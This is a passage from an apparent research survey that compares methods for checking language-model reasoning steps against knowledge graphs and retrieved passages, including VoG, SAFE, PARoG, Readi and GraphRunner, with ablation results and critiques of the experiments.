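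Hits@1 is a poor proxy for grounding. ToG takes every hop from the graph but still scores 8 points below RoG with GPT-3.5. Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 Turbo raises ToG's Hits@1 by 7 points on WebQSP and 11 on CWQ, although its steps come from the graph in both cases. *SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) uses the term "spurious correctness" for right answers reached through ungrounded or flawed steps.

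Comparisons of RoG and ToG usually use different models to read the evidence. In *Less but Sufficient*, Jwa, Oh and colleagues (2026) gave facts from each system to the same seven open models with the same prompt. On WebQSP, the models had a Hit score of 76.6% with RoG's facts and 63.3% with ToG's. They scored 78.6% with up to 100 triples from SubgraphRAG, which ranks triples by relevance instead of exploring hop by hop. All three systems supply real graph facts, so the differences come from which facts they select. ToG's selection also depends on the model that explores the graph, so a stronger model might have narrowed the gap.

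A system can also answer correctly without following the expected path. Park and colleagues compared the relations in ProgRAG's paths with those in the reference queries for CWQ. ProgRAG found every reference relation for 65% of the questions but answered 73.7% correctly. If both figures describe the same run, ProgRAG missed at least one reference relation in at least 12% of the questions it answered correctly. It may have found another valid path for some of these, since Freebase often records the same information in more than one way.

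### Checking predictions against the graph

Verify-on-Graph (VoG) writes an initial plan, retrieves facts from the graph, checks after each step whether the plan still makes sense given the evidence, and revises it if necessary (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *VoG*).

A third-party summary of *VoG* explains the loop in more detail. Each step of the plan contains a thought, an action and a prediction of what the graph will return. A retrieval agent carries out the action by choosing relations and then entities. A verification agent compares the resulting triples with the prediction, and DeBERTa, a smaller pretrained language model, provides a second check. If the prediction and the triples do not match, the planning agent rewrites the remaining steps.

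Suppose a plan for a question about JaMarcus Russell's birthplace predicts "Tampa" and the graph returns "Mobile". Here the model was wrong, and the rest of the plan can start from Mobile. But a mismatch can also mean that the system followed the wrong relation. Rewriting the later steps may then not be enough, because the search has already reached the wrong entity. *Cite What You Explore* (2026), which uses a similar loop with medical graphs, instead leaves out the evidence from a failed step and plans again from that step.

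A revision needs some context, and VoG has three options. The planning agent can see only the latest triples, the latest triples and the relations available next, or the entire plan and history. VoG treats this choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to learn which of several slot machines pays best. It uses a rule called UCB, for upper confidence bound. In its standard form, the rule picks the option with the highest value of

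average reward + c × √(ln N / n)

where n counts the uses of that option, N counts the uses of all options, and c sets how strongly the rule favors options with few uses. Suppose that c = 0.5 and the three options have average rewards of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 after six, three and one uses. Their values are 0.91, 0.94 and 1.16, so the system next tries the full history, even though it has the lowest average so far. VoG adjusts the rule for the current context. Its rewards include measures of coherence and of agreement among candidate plans, so the bandit learns which context produces plans that score well, and these may not always be the plans that lead to correct answers.

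The summary also lists ablation results with GPT-3.5. The scores are exact-match accuracy in percent, and WebQuestions is the older collection behind WebQSP.

| Version | CWQ | WebQSP | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete VoG | 64.7 | 83.2 | 63.0 |
| Revision sees only the latest triples | 60.1 | 80.6 | 58.2 |
| No verification or revision | 51.7 | 72.1 | 55.8 |

Verification and revision together add 7 to 13 points, more than the checks in FiDeLiS do. Even when a revision uses only the latest triples, they add 8.4 points on CWQ, 8.5 on WebQSP and 2.4 on WebQuestions.

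The gain from verification is large partly because VoG is weak without it. VoG then has to follow a plan that the model wrote before it was given any facts from the graph. One such plan was to get from Costa Rica's national anthem to the country's currency through the anthem's language. ToG has no such plan to correct, because its model is given the available relations before each choice. In other papers, ToG scores 57% to 59% on CWQ with GPT-3.5, compared with 51.7% for VoG without verification.

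The ablation also does not show how much the verifier itself contributes. Revising the plan lets the planning agent use new facts, which could help even if the verifier's verdicts were random. Comparing the system with a version that revised the plan after every step, whatever the verdict, would separate the effect of the verdicts from the effect of revision.

With GPT-4, the complete VoG scored 77.6% on CWQ and 88.7% on WebQSP, compared with 67.6% and 82.6% for ToG. It beat the strongest earlier system in the comparison by only 2.6 points on CWQ and 1.4 on WebQSP. With the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, it led by 7.3 and 8.8 points, so weaker models may benefit more from this kind of system.

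### Revising an answer from memory

*Plan-Answer-Refine-on-Graph* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of revision more cleanly. Its system, PARoG, splits a question into smaller ones. The model answers each from memory, explores the graph, and refines its answer using the triples it found. The version without refinement also explores the graph, so both versions have access to its facts. The table shows Hits@1 without and with refinement.

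| Model | WebQSP | GrailQA | CWQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 88.0 → 89.3 | 78.9 → 82.7 | 69.2 → 73.3 |
| GPT-4 | 89.7 → 91.2 | 85.5 → 87.2 | 77.2 → 79.3 |

All six scores rise, but by no more than 4.1 points. The gain of 1.3 points on WebQSP with GPT-3.5 is no larger than the margin of error that Shi and colleagues report for the complete system. On GrailQA and CWQ, the gains are about half as large with GPT-4 as with GPT-3.5. FiDeLiS's lead over ToG also shrinks with GPT-4, from 4.2 to 2.6 points on WebQSP and from 5.5 to 3.0 on CWQ. Today's models are far stronger than either GPT model, so the same checks may add less now.

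Shi and colleagues also report that PARoG corrects 62% of the wrong first answers on CWQ and 77% on GrailQA. These rates seem much more impressive than the ablation results because they include the benefit of having the graph at all. They also do not count correct first answers that refinement makes wrong.

Refinement in PARoG can add ungrounded steps as well as remove them. If the model rejects the retrieved facts as a poor fit for the question, it keeps the answer it generated from memory. This may raise accuracy when the graph is unhelpful, but it leaves the answer without support from the graph.

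In one example from the paper, a false intermediate answer remains after refinement, but the final answer is correct. The question is which country bordering France contains an airport that serves Nijmegen, a Dutch city. For the part about the airport, the model first answers "Russia", and after refinement it answers "Germany and Russia". The system then keeps only the countries that also border France, which leaves Germany.

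### Checking confidence and giving feedback

ProgRAG also divides a question into smaller ones, but it uses the number of smaller questions to decide how many hops to take, so it doesn't need ToG's sufficiency check. For each smaller question, search programs collect likely triples from the graph and the model picks an answer. ProgRAG then measures how uncertain the model was when it wrote the first token of that answer. If the uncertainty is above a threshold, ProgRAG adds the highest-ranked triples as evidence and refines the answer.

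With Gemma 2 9B, removing this uncertainty check lowered Hits@1 from 88.5% to 87.2% on WebQSP and from 73.7% to 68.5% on CWQ. The larger loss on CWQ makes sense, since an early error can affect more later steps on longer questions. But the check measures confidence and does not compare the answer with a triple, so a confident mistake would pass. GPT-4o-mini does not provide the probabilities that the check needs, so ProgRAG ran without it on that model and scored 90.4% on WebQSP and 73.3% on CWQ.

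Dividing the question into smaller ones made a much larger difference on CWQ than on WebQSP. Removing this stage lowered the CWQ score to 51.1%, while the score on WebQSP, which has mostly simple questions, fell by only half a point. Park and colleagues take the CWQ result as support for setting the search depth in advance, but the smaller questions also guide every search for relations and triples, so losing that guidance may explain some of the drop.

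*KBQA-R1* (2025) tests the effect of removing feedback between steps. It trains a model with reinforcement learning to build a graph query over several turns, with a response from the graph after each. When the model had to write the complete query in one turn, performance fell by about 25% on average, the largest drop in the ablation. The responses both expose errors and show the model which facts and relations exist, so the drop reflects the loss of both kinds of information, as it does in VoG.

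### A sufficiency check without a language model

A program can also test whether the facts are sufficient. Jwa and colleagues use similar training questions to predict the relations needed to answer a new one, and the facts pass if following those relations produces an answer. For WebQSP, they take a vote among the relation sequences of the ten most similar questions, giving closer matches more weight, and the winning sequence needs 60% of the vote. For "who did vladimir lenin marry?", the predicted relations lead from Lenin to a marriage record and then to Nadezhda Krupskaya.

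This is a mechanical counterpart to FiDeLiS's global check. It can still let through a misreading of the question, because the wrong sequence of relations can also produce an answer. Of the answers that passed on questions Jwa and colleagues had set aside for testing, 81.5% were correct on WebQSP and 62.1% on CWQ.

They then accepted an answer only if the check passed and the relations led to exactly one entity. This raised precision to 89.8% on WebQSP and 95.9% on CWQ, but the system could answer only 17.6% of WebQSP and 4.9% of CWQ questions this way.

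## Controlled comparisons of no check, self-check and an outside verifier

An ablation often removes more than a check, so it cannot isolate the check's effect. A more direct test keeps the same model writing the steps and changes only the checking. Kwon and colleagues ran such a test by having each model answer the same questions about Wikipedia passages with no check, with a self-check, and with SAFE, which adds an outside verifier trained for the purpose.

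### How SAFE checks a step

The model that answers the question, called the generator, receives the question and ten passages, some of them irrelevant. It writes one step at a time. A step can take one fact from one passage, draw one conclusion from earlier steps, or give the final answer. Each fact must be simple enough to write as a triple, meaning two entities and the relation between them, and the passages must support all three parts.

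After each step, the verifier reads the question q, the passages P and the steps so far, and produces

(yₜ, dₜ, gₜ) = F(q, P, s₁ … sₜ)

Here yₜ is a verdict (either "correct" or a type of error), dₜ is a diagnosis that explains the verdict, and gₜ is guidance on what to do next. After an error, the generator rewrites the step with the diagnosis and guidance in its prompt. It gets up to three retries, and a path can have at most ten steps. In the self-check, the generator produces the same three outputs about its own step.

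The errors fall into four categories. The table gives examples of how they might apply to the question about the 7th Earl of Exeter's paternal grandfather.

| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural | repeating a step, going off topic, announcing a plan instead of acting, or continuing after the answer is clear | His mother is Elizabeth Brownlow |
| Attribution | adding to or contradicting the passages, overlooking a fact in them, or using a fact before linking it to the question | His father is the 4th Earl |
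| Logical | drawing a conclusion that does not follow | The 6th Earl is his father, so the 6th Earl is his grandfather |
| Final answer | giving an answer that does not match the steps | "The 6th Earl", after the steps have reached the 5th |

The verifier looks for procedural errors first and stops at the first error it finds. It therefore rejects the step about Elizabeth Brownlow without checking whether the passages support it, even though a lookup would pass the step.

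The verifier is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B. A much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, created its training data by writing correct paths for training questions from three benchmarks, then replacing single steps with deliberate errors of a chosen type. The resulting data had about 3,900 correct examples and 7,600 with an injected error. Kwon and colleagues then studied the mistakes of a first version of the verifier, such as confusing entities with similar names, and added 848 harder examples. This addition raised the generators' average accuracy by 2.9 points and that of Llama 3.1 8B by 6.1, so injected errors alone do not prepare a verifier for all the mistakes that models make.

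### Accuracy with each kind of check

The main experiment used five open models as generators and 1,000 questions from each of 2WikiMultihopQA, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the three benchmarks, with gpt-oss-120b as the judge.

| Generator | No check | Self-check | Outside verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8 | 74.9 | 86.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 80.7 | 75.1 | 85.6 |
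| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.6 | 74.3 | 85.4 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 80.6 | 77.5 | 86.3 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 78.0 | 74.1 | 84.3 |
| Average | 76.7 | 75.2 | 85.6 |

The outside verifier raised accuracy for every generator on every benchmark. Average accuracy rose most on MuSiQue, from 63.9% to 75.6%, compared with 80.8% to 90.8% on 2WikiMultihopQA and 85.5% to 90.3% on HotpotQA. Kwon and colleagues suggest that checks help most when errors can accumulate over many steps, but MuSiQue also had the most wrong answers to begin with. The verifier reduced wrong answers by about a third on MuSiQue and HotpotQA, and by half on 2WikiMultihopQA, which supplied nearly half of the verifier's training examples.

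The self-check lowered accuracy for four of the five generators. Llama's reported accuracy rose from 66.6% to 74.3%, but the 74.3% is probably a mistake or from a different run, because other results in the same paper show a drop. On a smaller set of 300 questions, the self-check lowered Llama's accuracy from 66.3% to 56.7%. When a second model judged the answers from the main experiment, Llama's score fell from 63.8% to 56.2%. For the other four generators, the two judges' self-check scores differ by less than three points. Replacing the 74.3% with 56.7% would make the self-check average about 72%.

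The self-check would have looked helpful if answers had been scored only by exact matching. The share of answers that matched the reference word for word rose from 48.9% with no check to 52.4% with the self-check, but the share that the judge considered correct fell. The self-check apparently moved some answers closer to the expected wording and made others wrong.

The second judge, Llama-3.3-70B, was needed because gpt-oss-120b had also generated the verifier's training data and might give higher scores to answers that resembled its own. With Llama as judge, the averages are 73.2% with no check, 69.6% with the self-check and 85.0% with the outside verifier, so the outside verifier's advantage holds with both judges.

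The choice of questions is harder to correct for. Kwon and colleagues tested only questions for which their own pipeline had found a complete path of triples, and they trained their verifier on other questions from the same benchmarks. Both choices probably favor SAFE. Even in the condition with no check, the generator writes one small step per turn instead of the whole path at once. The experiment therefore measures the value of adding a check to stepwise writing, and an ordinary chain of thought might score higher or lower than 76.7%.

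### Why models miss their own mistakes

One question was whether Missisa Lake and Lake Eden are in the same country. The generator wrote that Lake Eden is in New York, citing Passage 1. Passage 1 describes a place in New York called Eden, while Passage 10 places Lake Eden in Alberta, Canada. The self-check approved the step. SAFE's verifier labeled the step a contradiction and returned feedback to place the lake in Alberta.

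A self-check can also make a reasoning error worse. Another question required the 1900 population of Tucson, Arizona's second-largest city. The generator confused Tucson with Phoenix, and the self-check's feedback was to look for the population of Phoenix. When the passages did not contain that figure, the feedback was to use external sources. The generator then answered 10,611, although the passages gave Tucson's population as 7,531.

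Models also approve too many of their own mistakes when no passages are involved. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 models on nine benchmarks of logic, mathematics and knowledge. A verifier gave one verdict on each complete solution. The researchers measured its value as

verifier gain = share of accepted solutions that are correct − share of all solutions that are correct

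The gain is q − v in the earlier notation, applied to solutions instead of steps. A checker that raises the share of correct solutions from 67% to 95% has a gain of 28 points. Gains were smallest when models checked their own solutions, somewhat larger when they checked those of other models in the same family, and largest when they checked those of models from other families. More accurate models were more likely to accept their own wrong solutions.

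Lu and colleagues offer two explanations. Models tend to favor solutions that resemble their own reasoning, and recent reasoning models already check themselves as they write, so a second check by the same model finds little more. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

SAFE's verifier was trained on more than 11,000 examples and the self-checking generators had none, so the verifier had the advantage of training as well as independence. In the Qwen 3 8B row, the verifier is a fine-tuned copy of the generator, yet accuracy was 86.3% with the verifier and 77.5% with the self-check. The verifier therefore doesn't need to come from a different model family, and training could account for most of the difference. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) makes this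 more plausible, because it reports that small models judge their own solutions much more accurately after training on that task. SAFE lacks a comparison with a generator that was trained on the same examples and then checked its own steps.

The quality of the verifier's training examples matters too. On 300 questions, three of the generators averaged 76.0% with no check. A verifier trained on data from gpt-oss-120b raised this to 87.2%, while one trained on data from a smaller teacher, gpt-oss-20b, raised it to 83.4%.

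### Verdicts, diagnosis and guidance

A verifier that gives the location of Lake Eden both rejects a step and helps the model correct it. Kwon and colleagues measured the effect of this help by withholding either the diagnosis or the guidance. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Generator | No check | Diagnosis only | Guidance only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8 | 81.9 | 85.5 | 86.2 |
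| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.6 | 77.9 | 85.4 | 85.4 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 80.6 | 84.3 | 85.9 | 86.3 |

Guidance alone produced an average gain of 10.6 points, compared with 6.4 for diagnosis alone and 11.0 for both together. A diagnosis can also reveal the right fact, as it did for Lake Eden, so a verdict of "wrong" with no explanation might help even less.

The verifier is also instructed to name the next action after a correct step, and the generator is instructed to prioritize that guidance. The verifier therefore plans the reasoning as well as checking it. This could explain why all five generators scored within two points of one another with the verifier, although their scores ranged from 66.6% to 80.7% without a check. Kwon and colleagues could have tested this by having the verifier model answer the questions alone, or by having it give guidance without rejecting any steps.

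Jeon and colleagues tested feedback that gives much less help. Their triple-matching program, GraphRail, can also run while a search agent works, adding one of several fixed messages to the agent's next input. A message might tell the agent that it needs more evidence, has overlooked a retrieved fact, or should reconsider a claim, but it does not supply the answer. The table shows exact-match accuracy without and with these messages for three search agents, using the largest version of GraphRail and 500 questions per benchmark.

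| Agent | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 56.6 → 57.8 | 38.8 → 46.4 | 11.2 → 13.6 |
| ReSearch | 56.4 → 55.6 | 49.4 → 53.0 | 19.4 → 19.4 |
| ReAct | 42.0 → 40.4 | 42.8 → 41.0 | 7.6 → 11.0 |

The average gain is only about 1.6 points. These agents also had to find their own documents, so the feedback alone does not explain the difference from SAFE. Jeon and colleagues attribute ReAct's losses to its format, which mixes the messages with retrieved text and makes the agent turn the messages into a strict search command. Kwon and colleagues likewise saw generators ignore accurate guidance, so a correct verdict helps only if the generator can act on it.

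If part of SAFE's gain comes from planning, generators that plan well should benefit less. Kwon and colleagues ran a smaller test with two stronger models, using 100 questions from each benchmark. SAFE raised average accuracy from 85.0% to 88.0% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and from 86.7% to 90.0% for GPT-5.4 mini. The self-check again lowered accuracy below the unchecked baseline, to 82.7% and 84.3% respectively.

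GPT-5.4 mini improved only on 2WikiMultihopQA, where its score rose from 85% to 97%. Its score stayed at 93% on HotpotQA and fell from 82% to 80% on MuSiQue. The fall is only two questions and could easily be chance, but the average gains are also small, at nine or ten more correct answers out of 300. The stronger models in use today might gain even less from an eight-billion-parameter verifier, or might need a better one.

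### How much of the gain comes from grounding

Procedural errors, mainly repetition and off-topic steps, made up 64.1% of the errors that SAFE's verifier found. Attribution errors therefore made up at most 35.9%, and some of those were not grounding failures either.

For example, one question was which of two films had the director who died first. The generator began with Chester Withey's date of death, which was in the passages. The verifier recorded an attribution error because no earlier step had identified Withey as the director of either film. With the self-check, the generator skipped that link and answered with Withey's name instead of his film, even though every fact it had used was grounded.

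The order of the checks could make the count of grounding failures too low. An invented step that is also off topic counts only as procedural, so the 64.1% may include steps that the passages do not support.

Writing one step at a time may encourage procedural errors, since the generator has up to ten turns and can repeat itself. Chains of thought written all at once seem to stray from the question less. Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, had people label 3,360 steps from such chains and found 98.6% relevant to the question, though they had no separate label for repetition. SAFE may therefore be fixing some errors that its step-by-step format creates.

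Kwon and colleagues also found that 59.0% of the errors occurred in the first three steps, and they cite this as a reason to check early. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how long the paths were. If every path had five steps and errors were equally likely at each, 60% would fall in the first three. Early errors can still do more damage than later ones, because more steps build on them.

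Another experiment removed one category of examples at a time from the verifier's training. The average accuracy of three generators fell by 2.1 points without the attribution examples, 1.8 without the procedural ones and 1.0 without the logical ones. Even with the verifier trained without attribution examples, the generators scored about nine points higher than with no check. That verifier could still have corrected some ungrounded steps under another label or through its guidance, so the nine points may overstate the gain from fixing other kinds of error. Still, the result fits with the error counts and suggests that keeping the generator on the question matters about as much as keeping it to the passages.

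### Unsupported claims, and when to correct them

These tests measure answer accuracy, so they show only indirectly whether ungrounded steps became rarer. Kang, Ni and Yao (2023) measured support directly in an older experiment, *EVER*, in which models wrote biographies of 183 people sentence by sentence. After each sentence, the model picked out details such as dates and jobs, turned them into yes-or-no questions, and answered them. It rewrote the sentence if a detail was wrong or lacked evidence. The table shows the percentage of facts in the biographies that a version of ChatGPT, given retrieved text, judged to be supported.

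| Model | No check | Self-check from memory | Self-check with search results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 36.8 | 46.7 | 76.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40.3 | 47.5 | 79.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 71.8 | 75.2 | 94.5 |

For GPT-3.5, the share of unsupported facts fell from 28.2% to 5.5% when the model could consult search results. Self-checking worked well here but failed in SAFE's experiment, probably because the search results gave the model information it lacked when it wrote the sentence. SAFE's generators had all ten passages from the start, so they gained no new information by checking their own steps. The biographies also show a large reduction in unsupported claims, but they are collections of facts rather than reasoning paths, and the search results helped the model write new facts as well as remove bad ones.

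Kang and colleagues argue that correcting each sentence before writing the next keeps early errors from causing later ones. They compared their method with RARR, which searches for evidence and revises a finished text. With GPT-3.5, RARR scored 74.3%, about 20 points below the sentence-by-sentence method. But RARR barely improved on unchecked text, so the version adapted for this test may have worked badly. Chain-of-Verification, in which a model questions its finished answer without searching, came much closer to the sentence-by-sentence approach. With the same 65-billion-parameter Llama model, it scored 71.4%, compared with 72.9% for sentence-by-sentence self-checks.

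On 500 HotpotQA questions, Kang and colleagues' method of checking each sentence had an exact-match score of 42.3%, compared with 40.3% for CRITIC, which corrects the whole chain of reasoning afterwards. CRITIC searched Google, while Kang and colleagues used the benchmark's own passages, and this could explain the two-point difference. They group Verify-and-Edit, another 2023 method, with CRITIC because it also waits until the chain is complete.

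*RAT* (2024), short for retrieval-augmented thoughts, provides a cleaner test of timing. A model drafts a full chain of thought, then revises it one step at a time with retrieved text, using the steps already revised in each search. The researchers compared this with retrieving text for the whole draft and revising it all at once. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, GPT-3.5 solved 47.3% with an ordinary chain of thought, 57.3% with revision all at once and 59.2% with revision step by step. Most of the gain therefore came from consulting a source at all. Revising step by step added 1.9 points, or about three problems, and writing code is quite different from answering factual questions.

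### How accurate the verifiers are

SAFE's error counts are the verifier's own verdicts. Researchers test how reliable such verdicts are by comparing them with human labels. Jacovi and colleagues built REVEAL, one of the first datasets for this purpose. It contains 1,002 chains of thought from three older models, including GPT-3. People labelled whether each step was relevant, whether up to three Wikipedia paragraphs supported its facts, and whether its conclusions followed from earlier steps.

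The next table gives the best result on each task. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each possible verdict, so a verifier cannot score well by always giving the most common verdict.

| Task | Best verifier | Macro-F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Does the paragraph support the step? | T5, trained to judge whether one text supports another | 88.4 |
| Does it support it, contradict it or do neither? | PaLM-2-L | 70.7 |
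| Does the step follow from earlier ones? | PaLM-2-L | 77.6 |

The verifiers were better at judging whether a step was supported than whether its logic was correct, and missing support was also the more common problem. At least one step lacked full support in 77.3% of chains, while 18.5% contained a logical error. The T5 model, with 11 billion parameters, beat much larger models at judging support but scored 47.3% on logic.

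A verifier can be right that a step is unsupported and still reject a true step. Jacovi and colleagues examined 40 steps that the retrieved paragraphs did not support and found that 21 were true, so a system that rejected every unsupported step would have discarded about as many true steps as false ones. For 13 of the true steps, the paragraph was relevant but a reader needed further knowledge to confirm the step, such as which football teams play in Spain's La Liga. For another six, the search had found the wrong paragraph.

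Newer tests suggest that judging whether a source supports a claim remains difficult. In *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026), models judged whether sources, which were not limited to text, supported individual facts. Gemini 3 Pro had the best F1 on 917 human-labelled examples, at 73.1%, and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash was 0.2 points behind. These scores are not comparable with REVEAL's because the sources are harder to read.

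The wording of the check can matter more than the model. For a question about Billy Giles's place of death, a verifier may discard a passage saying that Belfast uses the pound sterling, because it compares the passage with the whole question and the passage doesn't mention Giles. *Verification Without Sufficiency* (2026) tested for this error on multi-hop questions. Checks against the whole question favored passages about the entity it named and became less accurate as the number of hops grew. When the check used only the sub-question for the current hop, its score for separating useful passages from irrelevant ones rose from 0.546, little better than guessing, to 0.840.

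Omissions are particularly hard to detect. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), models looked for flaws in reasoning chains that each had a missing premise, a contradiction or an invented claim. Missing premises were the hardest flaw for every model to detect, and for human readers too. A check that covers only what a step says would have the same difficulty with the film directors.

Many verifiers also miss errors. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found that weaker verifiers marked nearly every step in difficult mathematics as correct. Jeon and colleagues compared GPT-4.1-mini's flags with human labels. At least 80% of the flags were correct for each of the three search agents on each benchmark, but the model flagged only 32% to 62% of the faulty runs.

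GraphRail found more than 85% of the faulty runs in every setting, partly because it flags nearly everything. People judged 93.8% of Search-R1's MuSiQue runs faulty, so flagging every run would be right 93.8% of the time. GraphRail's best version was right 94.6% of the time. Both sets of labels apply to whole runs, and a verifier's performance on single steps could be different. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) makes it possible to test this, because it provides human labels for 8,509 individual actions by agents, some of them answering multi-hop questions.

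REVEAL also allows a comparison between judging each step and judging a whole chain. When PaLM-2-L gave a single verdict on a chain, its macro-F1 was 61.9%. When it judged each step and a program rejected any chain with a bad step, the score rose to 76.4%. For GPT-3, the same change raised the score from 35.6% to 71.9%. About 80% of the chains were incorrect, so always answering "incorrect" would have scored 44%, and three of the four models scored lower than that with a single verdict. Judging each step mainly helped the models recognize incorrect chains. They remained poor at recognizing correct chains, with an F1 of no more than 56% under either method.

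## Checking a whole plan once, and what each arrangement costs

When a model judges every step, each step takes at least one extra model call. A system can use fewer calls by having the model write the complete plan in one call, then checking the plan with a program before running it. RoG comes close, since its search drops plans that do not match Freebase, but unlike GraphRunner and Readi, it never sends a failed plan back to the model for repair.

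There are good reasons to expect a single check of the whole plan to work. The model plans with the whole question in view, so it is less likely to make a wrong first hop, such as from the 7th Earl to his mother, than a model that picks one hop at a time. A program can compare every relation in the plan with the graph using almost no computation. If the program also reports which hop failed, the model can repair that hop instead of discarding the whole path, which avoids most of the waste calculated earlier.

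### GraphRunner's three stages

Kashmira, Dantanarayana and colleagues (2025), in *GraphRunner*, divide the work into planning, verification and execution. To plan, a model receives the question, some worked examples and a description of the graph's structure, which lists the types of entity and the relations that can join them. A medical graph might have compounds and diseases, for instance, with "treats" as a relation between them. The model then writes a sequence of actions, choosing from three:

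- find the entities that match a description in the question
- follow a relation to neighboring entities, or keep going until the search reaches entities of a given type
- find the neighbors that several entities have in common

The second action can cover several hops at once, and the third saves a model from having to read and compare two lists.

Next, a program checks that each action in the plan is one of the three, that the types exist, and that each relation can start from the kind of entity the plan has reached. If an action fails, the program returns it to the model, which revises the plan. The plan runs only if it passes, and a second model call then turns the retrieved facts into an answer.

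GraphRunner therefore checks every step, but it looks up types instead of facts. This can show that people have fathers, but not that the graph records the father of the 6th Earl. The model also has to finish the plan before any of it runs, so it cannot use what one step finds to choose the next.

### How Readi repairs a path

*Call Me When Necessary* (Cheng, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes Readi, which tests the plan against the facts themselves. A model writes a path of relations, in ordinary words, starting from each entity in the question. For each relation, a search program finds the five most similar relation names in Freebase. Readi then follows the path hop by hop, and a hop succeeds if any of the five names connects to the entity reached so far. The model does nothing more unless the path gets stuck.

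Their example is the question of which country borders France and contains an airport serving Nijmegen. The model's path starts at France with the relation "border", which the program matches to the Freebase relation "adjoin". That relation leads to an intermediate entity, which records the border between two countries but is not a country. The program reports the problem to the model, along with the part of the path that worked and the relations available where the path stopped. Adding one of these, "country", extends the path to Germany.

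Between 46% and 60% of Readi's first drafts ran on the graph without edits. Readi averaged 1.55 editing calls, which Cheng and colleagues compare with four to eight calls for systems that work step by step. Readi also needs one call for the first draft and another for the answer, so if 1.55 is the average over all questions, the total is about 3.6 calls per question.

On three-hop questions about movies, Readi with GPT-3.5 answered 99.4% correctly, compared with 87.0% for StructGPT, which consults the graph step by step. On the Freebase benchmarks, Readi with GPT-4 scored 78.7% on WebQSP and 67.0% on CWQ, below the 82.6% and 68.5% that Luo and colleagues list for ToG with GPT-4. These Freebase figures come from different papers, but they suggest that making fewer calls may somewhat reduce Readi's accuracy when the graph has thousands of relations.

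The check is also lenient because it accepts any of five similar relations. For "border", the candidates include "near_by", but a country can be near France without bordering it. If only "near_by" had connected, the path would still have run and the model would have received no error message.

### GraphRunner against Graph-CoT

Kashmira and colleagues compared GraphRunner with Graph-CoT, the system from *Graph Chain-of-Thought* (2024), in which a model alternates between reasoning and moving one hop through the graph. Both used GPT-4 and were tested on GRBench, a set of 1,740 questions about ten graphs covering academic publishing, online shopping, healthcare, law and literature. According to *Graph Counselor* (2025), 700 of the questions need one hop, 910 need several, and 130 are harder and call for inductive reasoning.

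GraphRunner's share of correct answers, as judged by GPT-4, was 6 to 21 percentage points higher in all five domains. Kashmira and colleagues also sorted the failures of both systems by hand. The table gives each kind of error as a percentage of all questions.

| Error | Graph-CoT | GraphRunner |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination: an invented step or answer | 14.12 | 7.75 |
| Reasoning: steps that fit the graph but not the question | 33.97 | 29.85 |
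| Prompt too long for the model | 5.21 | 1.16 |
| Total | 53.30 | 38.76 |

Hallucination errors fell 45%, from about 246 questions to 135. Reasoning errors fell only 12%, from about 591 to 519, and make up more than three-quarters of GraphRunner's failures.

One of these failures occurred on the healthcare graph, which has separate relations for compounds that treat a disease and compounds that palliate it (relieve its symptoms). Answering the question required the "treats" relation, but the model planned to follow "palliates". The plan passed the check because both relations join compounds to diseases. The search then failed, and GraphRunner gave no answer.

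Looking up the actual facts might have caught this mistake, because following the relation from that entity apparently returned nothing. Readi would have returned the path for editing, and a step-by-step system could have tried another relation after an empty result. But if the graph had listed a compound that palliates the disease, all of these systems could have returned it as a treatment. Preventing that requires comparing the plan with the meaning of the question, as FiDeLiS's global check does. One extra model call might be enough to check a complete plan.

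The remaining hallucinations include some that no check on the plan could prevent. In a second example from Kashmira and colleagues, a verified plan ran successfully, but the model then ignored the retrieved facts and made up an answer.

### One check or many

The experiment did not compare checking a plan once with checking at every step, so it does not show that one check is better. Graph-CoT moves step by step but has no separate verifier. A failed move returns an error or nothing useful, which gives the model some feedback, but the model has to detect the problem itself.

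GraphRunner's actions also do more at once. If the model can find the authors that two papers share in one action instead of several, it has fewer chances to make a mistake and accumulates less text. This probably explains much of the fall in reasoning errors and overlong prompts, which together account for 8.2 points of the 14.5-point fall in the total. The verifier could account for at most the other 6.4 points, plus any overlong prompts it prevented by stopping bad plans early. Some of those 6.4 points may also come from the shorter plans.

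The one-hop questions isolate the verifier's effect slightly better, because multi-hop actions help little with them. On these questions, GraphRunner improved only marginally in most domains, but by about 44% in healthcare, whose graph has 11 entity types and 24 relation types. Kashmira and colleagues credit the verifier for the healthcare result. That is plausible, since a complicated structure gives the model more ways to write an invalid step. But the planning model's prompt also describes the whole structure, which might have prevented many of those steps without any verification.

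The benchmark may favor planning. Its creators wrote question templates by hand and filled them in from the graphs, so many questions need plans with the same structure. GraphRunner's prompt also contains example plans for various kinds of question. Kashmira and colleagues acknowledge the limited variety. Questions from real users would presumably fit the examples less well.

A direct test would run four versions with the same model, actions, examples and limit on tokens:

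- a whole plan with no check
- a whole plan with one structural check
- one action at a time with no check
- one action at a time with the same structural check before each

Comparing the first two versions would show how much checking a plan helps, and comparing the last two would show how much checking each step as it comes helps. Comparing the second with the fourth would show whether seeing earlier results helps the model enough to justify the extra calls. It would also help to count how many plans the verifier rejects and how many of those the model repairs, because a verifier that rejects 2% of plans cannot explain a large gain.

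### Time, calls and tokens

The table collects the costs per question. The token counts for RoG, GCR and ToG cover input only.

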